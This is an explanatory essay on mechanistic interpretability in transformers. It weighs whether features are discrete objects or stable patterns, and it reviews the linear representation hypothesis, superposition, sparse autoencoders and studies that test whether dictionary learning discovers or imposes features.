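# Are the features found inside transformers discrete objects or stable patterns of computation?

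## What is a feature, and what would make it an object rather than a pattern?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does by studying the computation inside it. They look for internal states that stand for recognisable things, and call these states features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many features that others have reported in language models, including the sentiment of a film review, the latitude of a city, the political leaning of a text and, in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the Golden Gate Bridge. Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

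Researchers disagree about what kind of thing a feature is. It may be a unit with its own boundaries, which a good method discovers and which researchers could in principle count, as chemists count elements. Or it may be a regularity in the network's activity, whose boundaries depend on how closely one looks and for what purpose. This matters in practice because an auditor could hope to list all the features and check for dangerous ones if they are countable units, but it is unclear what a complete list would be if they are regularities.

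### From text to token representations

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. A token representation is the vector the model holds for one token at one layer. The representation of "bank" starts out the same in every sentence, but the layers add information from the surrounding words, so it comes to differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans.

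"Added" is literal here. Each layer contains an attention module and a feedforward block, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and each of the two computes an output and adds it to the running vector. Write h(0) for the starting vector, and a(k) and m(k) for what the attention module and the MLP of layer k contribute. After layer ℓ the vector is

h(ℓ) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

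Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the sum in this form and leaves out the normalisation steps between modules, which for any single input amount to little more than a rescaling. A layer can remove what an earlier layer wrote only by adding a vector that cancels it.

Attention moves information between positions in the text. An attention module has several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position it can draw on, divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using those weights,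 maps the average back to the size of the residual stream, and adds the result to the stream at that position. In "Ada lost her keys", a head updating "her" might put most of its weight on "Ada", which would add information that earlier layers had placed at "Ada" to the representation of "her".

The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, whose entries are the neurons. It then applies a non-linear function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original size. In the original transformer, the function was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by comparing the final vector with a stored vector for that token, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

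Neurons were the first candidates for features. Some respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Neurons at least provide natural axes, which the residual stream lacks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could apply an invertible matrix to all of a model's word vectors and undo it in the weights that follow. The model would behave identically although every coordinate had changed, so a single coordinate of such a vector cannot be the unit of explanation.

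### Features as directions

The usual proposal is that features are directions in the space of activations (the numerical states of part of a network while it processes an input). On this linear representation hypothesis, the activation h for a given input is approximately a weighted sum,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the fixed direction of one feature and each α is the strength of that feature on this input. To estimate a strength, one takes the dot product of h with the direction. To strengthen a feature, one adds more of its direction. The best-known illustration is older than transformers: in some word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage and colleagues also offer an engineering reason to expect directions. Each layer begins with a matrix multiplication, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a directional feature in one step, whereas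 other formats would need further layers to decode.

A good deal of evidence supports the weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are directions. Known counterexamples count against the strong version, that all of them are. For example, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version, which most of the literature relies on, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that it never covered the non-linear feature in question.

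Their examples also show that whether researchers find a linear representation depends on which feature they look for. Researchers trained a small transformer on move sequences from the board game Othello, then trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property off activations) to recover the board. Probes for "black piece" and "white piece" reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the pieces were relabelled "my piece" and "your piece", probes on the same network reached 99 per cent. In the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, the relation between a country and its capital has a linear form while the relation between a company and its chief executive does not, apparently because countries and their capitals appear together more often in the training text.

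Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation has a definite meaning only if researchers state the model, the location in it, the feature and the dataset. They must also state whether a property can be decoded from the activations or whether the rest of the network uses it. Even then, they must choose which representations to treat as the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family whose members differ in this choice, which affects what counts as one feature. Rotating the whole space preserves every angle between directions, but stretching it does not, so two features that are perpendicular under one convention may not be under another.

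### More features than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with d. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks that had to compress a list of numbers into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. In one experiment, the list had five numbers and the network had two dimensions to store them in. When most of the numbers were usually non-zero, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each number was zero 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

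In the pentagon, five features are represented by vectors of length one in a plane, A to E, each 72 degrees from the next. If only A is active, with strength 1, the state of the network is the vector A. Each feature's reading is its dot product with that state, which here is the cosine of the angle between them. The reading is 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D, which are 144 degrees away. A ReLU with a bias of −0.31 subtracts 0.31 from every reading and replaces negative results with zero. This removes the false readings and leaves A with 0.69, which slightly longer vectors and a matching bias would bring back to 1. It also removes the reading of a feature active at less than 0.31.

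| Feature | A active: reading | A active: after threshold | A and C active: reading | A and C active: after threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| C | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| D | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| E | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

The right-hand columns show that the scheme fails when A and C are active together. Their sum points exactly along B, at 0.62 of its length. After the threshold, A and C read zero and B appears active, although it is absent. Nothing in the state distinguishes "A and C" from "a moderate amount of B". We can favour one description only by using a fact about the data, which is that if features are rarely active, one active feature is more likely than two. This is why superposition needs sparse features. It also means that an activation vector may not determine how it should be divided into parts.

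*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the direction along which a network represents a feature from the direction that best reads it, which complicates the idea that a feature has a single direction. Suppose only A and B exist. The dot product with A includes a false 0.31 whenever B is active, but a reading vector at right angles to B, and not to A, is unaffected by B and, at the right length, recovers A exactly. With all five directions in the plane, no such vector exists, so the threshold has to remove the false readings.

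It is uncertain how far any of this holds in large language models. Barez and colleagues classify superposition there as a hypothesis. It predicts polysemantic neurons, but these can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for every feature. Which features a model holds may also depend on its size. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that in narrow trained models some features have an appreciable vector and others have almost none, even when the features are all alike, and that every feature gains one as width grows. In the pentagon experiment, the five features were known to exist because the experimenters had put them into the data.

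### What the word "feature" refers to

That last point reflects one of several uses of the word "feature". In theoretical work, a feature is often an item that the theorist assumes. Elhage and colleagues had no independent way of knowing the true features of real data, so they generated artificial data and called each entry a feature. Their experiments show what a network does with discrete, separately varying properties, but not whether English text consists of such properties.

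In a more ambitious sense, a feature is one of the basic variables that the network's algorithm operates on, much as a compiled program operates on the variables its programmer declared. This assumes that there is one algorithm to recover. The strongest examples come from tiny networks with a single task, such as addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, and even for these networks researchers have had to revise their account of what the MLP computes.

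In everyday practice, researchers use the word more loosely, for a property of the input that the model represents in some state they can alter, where altering that state changes behaviour in sensible ways. Barez and colleagues define a feature roughly this way, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression.

Suppose a network sorts pictures into red apples, green apples, red pears and green pears. One analyst describes its middle layer with two features, colour and kind of fruit. Another uses four, one for each category. If a feature is a property the network represents, both can be right. If a feature is a primitive of the algorithm, which analyst is right depends on whether the next layer combines colour with kind or responds to four separate cases, and neither description may fit well. Some disputes about how many features a model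 has are disputes about whether to count represented properties or primitives of the algorithm.

The word "feature" is also used both for a representation and for what it represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, draw on a standard philosophical distinction between the vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, such as the firing of a neuron or a direction in activation space, and the content, which is what that state represents, such as a curve, a bridge or a positive mood. On a map, the blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages in which interpretability researchers switch between the two, sometimes within one paper. Elhage and colleagues use "feature" for contents, such as the colour red and a dog's snout, and elsewhere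 for vehicles, such as curve detectors. Researchers who use the word for vehicles also differ over which ones they mean. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it used for neurons, linear directions, dictionary entries and the nodes of circuits.

Counting vehicles and counting contents can give different totals, because one content may have several vehicles, in different layers or components, and a polysemantic neuron helps carry several contents. For example, researchers have found a single direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not show that the direction is the only vehicle for refusal, or that it fully captures how the model represents refusal.

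### The object, pattern and process views

On the object view, features are countable units with their own identity, and good methods discover them. The view is appealing because "cat" and "car" seem to be two features, whereas "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of them, even though all three are equally valid as vectors. Elhage and colleagues use this example, and they suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones in which each feature would have its own neuron. Their working definition of a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They concede that this is slightly circular, but it fits the idea that the units exist before anyone looks for them and that interference only blurs them.

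The clearest form of the object view is the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a large enough catalogue of features describes the model completely. The strong linear representation hypothesis requires only that everything the model represents has a direction. The strong feature hypothesis also requires each direction to have one meaning that a person could state without knowing the rest of the network. A variable that counts the passes through some internal loop could have a direction and still fail that condition, since it corresponds to nothing in the text. Some knowledge may have no direction at all. A chess program can prefer a move because a deep search favours it, yet contain no single state that represents the reason. Few researchers defend the hypothesis in this bare form, but the plan to make a model safe by listing its features and checking each one depends on something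 close to it. Completeness is hard even to define. Anthropic researchers who had extracted millions of features from one model thought the full set was orders of magnitude larger, but *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) observes that they didn't define precisely what a full set would be.

The pattern view holds that features are regularities in the network's activity, real to the extent that they support prediction and intervention, with boundaries that depend on scale and purpose. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without supposing that one of these levels is the true division of living things. Williams and colleagues, who argue for a version of the pattern view, see no reason to expect a uniquely correct division of a neural network either. They would judge each proposed division by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour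 and intervene. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary, often split one feature into several when researchers enlarge the dictionary. This splitting is a defect if there is one correct list of features, but much less troubling if a coarse list and a fine list can both be accurate. An opponent will say that usefulness is too weak a standard and would let in almost anything. The reply, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett develops in his work on "real patterns", is that the analyst does not decide which predictions come true.

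The process view goes further, holding that activity comes first and that any unit is a temporary product of it. Barez and colleagues note a similar proposal, that features may sometimes arise from the dynamics of circuits (groups of components that work together) without existing as explicitly represented objects. The architecture gives this view some support, since activations exist only while a model is processing text, and each layer alters what the previous one left. But the weights stay fixed after training, and the same matrices write along the same directions whenever the input is similar, so a defender of objects can point to those directions as what lasts. One can also accept the pattern view without accepting the process view, for instance by taking features to be stable statistical regularities and taking no position on whether activity is more basic than its products.

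### Five tests

An object in the ordinary sense has effects, holds together, can be found by different observers, is distinct from its neighbours and persists when its surroundings change. Each of these properties suggests a test of whether a feature is an object.

A state passes the test of causal role if changing it changes the model's behaviour in the way its supposed meaning predicts. Decoding a property from activations is not enough to show this because, as Lee and colleagues stress, the rest of the network may never use the information a probe can decode.

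An indivisible feature does not split into smaller features that each have their own effect on the output. If a "dog" feature splits into breeds this way, then either the breeds are the real units or the splitting has no natural stopping point.

Re-identification means that independent runs should find the same features. The runs may apply one method to one model from different seeds (random starting points), or they may compare models that were trained separately. If runs on the same model disagree, that casts doubt on the method or on whether a unique answer exists. Disagreement between separately trained models may mean only that they learned different solutions to a problem. Barez and colleagues judge the evidence for shared algorithms and recurring computational patterns to be better than the evidence for shared internal representations.

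A feature is separate only if it can vary without changing other features and a real boundary divides it from them. Points on a continuous curve would not qualify, even if each had a clear label. The angle between two features' directions is weak evidence of separateness, because even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lee and colleagues cite this fact against some earlier claims.

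The last test is whether a feature stays the same across layers and contexts. A direction that represents "French" in a model's tenth layer should also represent it in the twentieth, and should do so throughout a long document.

Failing one test does not rule out that a feature is an object, partly because undisputed objects fail some of the tests. Chemists count water molecules even though they divide into atoms, and a river changes its water and its course. Passing a test can also mislead. A traffic jam has a causal role, since it delays every driver in it, but it has no sharp edge and its membership changes by the minute. Vehicles and contents can also get different results. When a model carries the same content along one direction in an early layer and another direction in a later one, the content passes the test of constancy but the vehicle fails it.

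The method used to look for features may also be at fault. Two dictionaries may disagree because training got stuck in different local optima, and a probe may miss a feature because its designer chose the wrong categories, as happened with black and white in Othello. Such faults should shrink as methods improve. A failure is much harder to reconcile with the object view if it persists across many models despite better methods and takes a regular form that someone can describe.

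## How does dictionary learning find features, and how much of their discreteness does it supply?

Most of the features that researchers now report in large language models come from dictionary learning. This method approximates each activation as a sum of a few entries from a long list of directions (the dictionary), and it learns the list from the activations. Researchers do not have to choose the categories beforehand, so they avoid the kind of error that affected the first Othello probes. But the method produces a finite list of separate entries whatever the activations are like, and researchers set the length of the list before training. The list alone is therefore poor evidence that the model contains discrete units.

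### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which has one hidden layer. Researchers run a language model on a large amount of text, record its activations at one location and train the SAE to reproduce them, leaving the language model unchanged. Each unit in the SAE's hidden layer is called a latent and has its own entry in the dictionary.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard formulas. For an activation h, the encoder gives latent i the strength

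zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

where eᵢ is a learned vector and bᵢ a learned number. The dot product has no "off" state, since almost every activation has some component along almost every direction. The ReLU creates one, and a negative bᵢ raises the level that the dot product must exceed. The decoder then adds up the entries of the active latents:

ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the dictionary entry of latent i and c is a learned offset. Training adjusts all these vectors and numbers to minimise the average, over many activations, of

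|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁|d₁| + z₂|d₂| + z₃|d₃| + …)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, and researchers choose its weight λ. Without a penalty, a hidden layer wider than the activation could just copy it through. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its entry because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the strengths small and the entries long.

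The TopK variant replaces the penalty with a hard limit on the number of active latents. The encoder keeps the k highest-scoring latents and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error alone. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, so one token can use more latents than another. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs arrange the latents in nested groups and train the smaller groups to rebuild the activation on their own, which pushes those latents towards general properties.

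### One unit or two?

Suppose an activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the offset is zero. A dictionary with the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds it exactly, at strengths of 1.2 and 1.6. Since both entries have length one, the penalty is 2.8λ. A dictionary that contains (0.6, 0.8), which also has length one, rebuilds the activation exactly with that entry alone, at a strength of 2, so the penalty is only 2λ. If the two axes stood for "red" and "apple", the penalty would favour a single unit for "red apple", although nothing in the activation favours one unit over two.

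This is a general property of the penalty. The activation has length 2, and no set of entries can rebuild it exactly with a penalty below 2, just as no route between two points is shorter than the straight line. A single entry that points along the activation always achieves this minimum. With TopK, the ranking depends on k. When k = 2, both dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly, so training favors neither. When k = 1, the dictionary of two axes has to drop the 1.2, which leaves a squared error of 1.44, while the combined entry still rebuilds the activation exactly.

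However, training optimizes the dictionary over millions of activations, and the preference for compounds can disappear depending on how the two numbers vary across them. If the numbers always occur in the ratio of three to four, the dictionary needs only the entry (0.6, 0.8), and it seems fair to count one feature. If they vary independently and the dictionary has room for two entries, the axes do better over the whole dataset. For example, reconstructing the activation (1.6, 1.2) with (0.6, 0.8) alone leaves a squared error of at least 0.31.

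Adding a third entry, (0.6, 0.8), lowers the penalty for the activation (1, 2). The two axes alone give a penalty of 3, while 1.67 of (0.6, 0.8) plus 0.67 of (0, 1) gives 2.33. So a compound entry can lower the penalty even when the two properties vary independently, provided they are active together often enough to justify the extra entry. What counts as one unit therefore depends on the activations, the sparsity rule and the size of the dictionary.

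The penalty also shrinks strengths. With λ at 0.2, the best strength for (0.6, 0.8) is 1.9 instead of 2, because lowering the strength reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. Several newer designs, including JumpReLU, aim to reduce this shrinkage.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the vector that enters part of the model, such as an MLP, and predicts the vector that comes out. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2026) gives the example of a component that works mainly on word forms. A transcoder for that component would mostly have latents for word forms, whereas an SAE would also have to cover everything else in the activation. In practice the two kinds of dictionary overlap a good deal, since both begin by encoding an activation as a set of latents.

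SAEs trained separately on different layers tend to find many of the same features again. Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 2B, has 78 SAEs for the various parts of that model. A cross-layer transcoder avoids the repetition by using one set of latents for the whole network. Let z(k) be the strengths of the latents that read from layer k, and let D(k, ℓ) contain their entries for layer ℓ. The predicted output at layer ℓ is then

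D(1, ℓ)z(1) + D(2, ℓ)z(2) + … + D(ℓ, ℓ)z(ℓ)

One latent can have a different direction at each layer and still count as one feature, whereas separate SAEs for each layer would list it many times. The number of features here depends on what we decide to count as the same feature.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how the latents active on one prompt contribute to one another and to the output. Grindrod describes their analysis of a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Latents for capitals and for states become active, then one for Texas, which raises the probability of "Austin". The Texas latent is some evidence that the method discovers features, since "Texas" does not appear in the prompt and is the intermediate step a person would expect. But the graph's nodes are entries in a learned dictionary,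 so the way the graph divides the computation depends on how the dictionary was trained. A dictionary with different divisions might describe the same computation with other nodes.

### The case for discovery

In 2023, Anthropic researchers trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on a one-layer transformer. They found latents for Arabic script and for DNA sequences. It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues tested it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model.

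On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Many latents were "dead", meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Dead latents made up 2 per cent of the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent of the middle one and 65 per cent of the largest, leaving the largest with about 12 million working latents out of 34 million. We cannot treat 12 million as the model's true number of features, because the researchers expected better training to make some of the dead latents active.

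The best evidence for discovery was what the latents responded to. Almost all the passages that most strongly activated one latent referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. The latent also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. This transfer would be surprising if the latent only summarised a quirk of the training passages. For each of four latents, the researchers then asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well about a thousand activating passages matched the latent's proposed meaning. The passages that activated a latent strongly all matched well. However, the researchers had chosen these four because their meanings were straightforward, and did not present them as typical.

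Weaker activations were less specific. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, responded weakly to other bridges, tourist attractions and monuments. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the model might use activation strength to represent confidence, that the concept might have central and marginal cases, that overlapping directions might interfere, or that the SAE might separate features imperfectly. They also note that rounding weak activations down to zero can make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error. How sharp a feature looks therefore depends partly on where researchers set the threshold, even if the feature has a real centre.

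They had no independent standard for judging a dictionary either. They used the training loss as a guide, with one fixed weight for the penalty, and had little confidence that this was the best choice. The argument for discovery would be stronger if someone showed that, under some conditions, only one sparse description fits.

### When is a sparse description unique?

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues make such an argument in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025; journal version published in 2026 as *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*). They suppose that data arise from hidden variables, such as whether a scene contains an elephant, and that only a few of these are active at a time. An unknown process turns the variables into an image or a text, which a network then turns into an activation.

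Klindt and colleagues take as their first premise a theorem that Reizinger and colleagues proved in 2024 about networks trained to classify. If a certain kind of process generates the data, and the network reaches the lowest possible loss, then the network's activations are a linear function of the hidden variables in that process. This can be written y = Φz, where y is the activation, Φ is a fixed matrix and z lists the variables. Klindt and colleagues illustrate this with the vision model ViT-B/16. Its representation of an elephant plus its representation of a pink ball comes close to its representation of a picture with both, although the pixels of the pictures do not add up in this way.

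The next premise comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse signal from a small number of measurements. If at most K of N variables are active at once, an activation with M dimensions is enough to recover them with high probability, provided that M exceeds some constant times

K log(N/K)

With a million variables and 100 active at a time, the bound comes to about 920 before the constant. Ten million variables would raise it to only about 1,150. The bound allows a lot of superposition as long as few features are active together. The pentagon in the toy model violated this condition when A and C were both on.

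Compressed sensing assumes that Φ is known, whereas dictionary learning has to find it. Sparse coding theory guarantees that this is possible under suitable conditions, except for the order and scale of the dictionary entries. If those conditions held for a language model, the discreteness would lie in the hidden variables, and the sparsity rule would only help to find them. This is the best theoretical support for the object view.

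Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's premises are demanding. It assumes as many dimensions as hidden variables, so it does not cover superposition. It also places the variables on a sphere, whereas the argument from compressed sensing requires sparse variables. Some variables, such as the orientation of an object, form closed loops that a simple linear code can represent only approximately. Klindt and colleagues also concede that it is controversial to assume that a definite set of variables generates the data, but they reply that the argument works equally well if features are extracted from data. That version still assumes that there is a definite set to extract, which is much of what the object view asserts.

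To check the results on real networks, where nobody knows the true variables, they propose measuring how well people can interpret the recovered code, assuming that true features are more interpretable than mixtures of them. That is plausible for elephants and balls, but if some of a model's real variables make no sense to people, the check would favour the wrong dictionary. Adding up features also loses information about which ones belong together. "A blue triangle and a red square" has the same parts as "a blue square and a red triangle", so a plain sum gives both the same representation.

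SAEs may recover features imperfectly even where the theory holds. Their encoder computes each latent in one step, without accounting for what the other latents already represent. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each encoder vector equals its dictionary entry, and there is no threshold. On the activation (1.2, 1.6), all three latents fire and the output is (2.4, 3.2), twice the original activation. Training can reduce such errors but, according to Klindt and colleagues, an encoder this simple cannot achieve the best possible recovery, so they recommend more expressive encoders.

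A test on artificial data gives some reason for caution about that remedy. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from known features that were correlated and hierarchical. SAEs with a more expressive encoding procedure, matching pursuit, reconstructed the activations better by exploiting interference between features, without learning the features themselves.

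### Dictionaries for untrained networks

If latents reveal what a model has learned, SAEs should do much worse on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of similar size. In one version, they randomised everything except the learned word vectors. They also used Pythia's published weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a fresh random vector at each position, so that a word had no consistent representation.

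They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on the residual stream and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent from passages that activated it, then used the explanation to tell correctly marked activating tokens from incorrectly marked ones. On Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the two networks. In the smallest models, the explanation scores differed more clearly between trained and randomised networks.

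The likely reason is that text is already discrete. Each position holds exactly one token from the vocabulary, and a random network that gives each token a consistent vector preserves much of that structure. Heap and colleagues show this for a single matrix. If an activation is Dz, where z is sparse, multiplying it by any matrix W gives (WD)z, a sum of new directions with the same sparse strengths. In toy experiments, random networks with a non-linear layer seemed to make their inputs sparser. Part of the discreteness that SAEs find may therefore come from the text rather than from training or the sparsity penalty.

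Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if latents came to stand for things that many words can express. In randomised models, latents tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They conclude that a high average explanation score does not show that an SAE has found learned computation, but they do not claim that SAEs find none.

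### Dictionaries with random entries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised the dictionary instead. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was the sum of, on average, 20 of 3,200 features. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. The BatchTopK dictionary had entries close to only 3 of the 3,200 features, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them.

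This was a hard problem, because the activations had 100 dimensions and the compressed sensing bound, without its constant, is about 101. TopK's success nevertheless shows that the features could be recovered, and that what an SAE finds can depend heavily on its sparsity rule. When the researchers made some features much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common ones. An auditor looking for a rare but dangerous feature could therefore miss it in a dictionary that reconstructs activations well.

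For the test on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one baseline, they kept the decoder's random entries and trained only the encoder. In another, they kept the encoder's random vectors, which fixed the direction each latent responded to. In a third, called soft-frozen, each decoder entry could move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above.

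They scored reconstruction by explained variance. For causal editing, they copied the values of certain latents from one word to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris, such as the language people speak there. The reconstruction scores below are for JumpReLU SAEs with about 160 active latents, and the editing scores are for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 or more.

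| Dictionary | Explained variance | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

In an automated test of interpretability, BatchTopK latents averaged 0.90 after full training and 0.88 with a soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues also measured how well a single latent could identify a concept such as a profession or a language. The fully trained SAE and the one with a fully frozen decoder both scored 0.70, while the one with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50. Among tens of thousands of latents, some are bound to correlate with any given concept.

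According to the study's abstract, the baselines "match" trained SAEs, but this mostly applies to the soft-frozen version. The fully frozen dictionaries did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. The soft-frozen version is far from random. An entry with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that start, which leaves considerable room to learn, especially with a free encoder.

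Some of the smaller differences may be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated standard tests on one unchanged SAE for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, varying only the random seed. He estimates that two scores for identifying concepts from a single latent must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues report a smaller gap of 0.03 between a trained SAE and a baseline (0.72 against 0.69). The threshold for the editing score is only about 0.004, so the frozen dictionaries' much lower editing scores are very unlikely to be noise.

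Chanin also found that two other benchmarks could give SAEs worse scores the longer they trained. Reconstruction error separated SAEs more clearly than any other quality measure he tested. This is a problem because, on the artificial data, an SAE can reconstruct its input well while finding few of the true features.

### Do latents fire whenever they should?

A label describes the passages that activate a latent, but similar passages may not activate it. For example, a latent labelled "harmful requests" might activate on only some harmful requests. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using labels, which are often too broad. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the latent. For a latent that activates on "watermelon", the new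 passages also mention watermelons.

The study sampled 10,000 latents from an SAE with a million latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It excluded those that fired too rarely or did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples, which left 2,061. Most of these responded well to new test passages. But among the 1,347 with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to no more than half of the new passages, and 23 to no more than a fifth. In a blind comparison, human judges rated 79 per cent of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83 per cent of the real examples, so poor test passages do not explain most of the failures.

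These results are fairly favourable to the object view, at least for the common latents with short contexts that remained after the exclusions. The misses are harder to reconcile with it. In some known cases, a latent for "maths" does not fire because a more specific latent for "algebra" fires instead, which reduces the sparsity penalty. The boundary of the "maths" latent then depends on which other latents are in the dictionary. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

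### From reconstruction to parts

An SAE rebuilds an activation by adding up dictionary entries, so one could argue that the activation must be made of those entries. If that were right, most of these tests would be unnecessary.

Grindrod considers this argument and rejects it with an analogy. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be duplicates, and we could rebuild many words from a limited stock of them. The shared columns would be real, but they would reflect the font, the page and the way of cutting, and we could learn nothing from them about what the words mean. Similarly, a set of latents can rebuild an activation without being the parts of what the activation represents.

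The entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6), but so can (0.6, 0.8) alone, and so can endless other combinations. If helping to rebuild an activation were enough to make an entry part of it, all of these entries would be parts. One could accept that, but then being a part would no longer single out one list of features. The problem also arises in practice, since the random entries in the frozen dictionaries still accounted for more than half the variance.

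A defender can answer that many latents have recognisable meanings, unlike columns of ink. Grindrod agrees that this is suggestive, but doubts that the meanings of latents combine into the meanings of words. He examines the word "growing" in the third sentence of *Moby-Dick*, using the dictionary from 2023. Four latents contribute noticeably: one for forms of "grow", one for the ending "-ing", one that seems to concern the first person and the passage of time, and one for verbs about the body. All four fit the sentence, but the latent for "grow" carries nearly the whole meaning of the word, and the others add grammar and context. Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually clean. In most cases more latents fire, and some are hard to connect with the word.

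He nevertheless wants features to be countable, because he pictures meaning as a network of separate items linked by similarity. The difficulty is that there is always a third direction between any two. He answers that nobody expects a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems", two latents in Gemma 2 2B. That may be right, but it relies on our intuitions about meaning and doesn't show that the model uses the two directions as separate units and makes no use of those between them.

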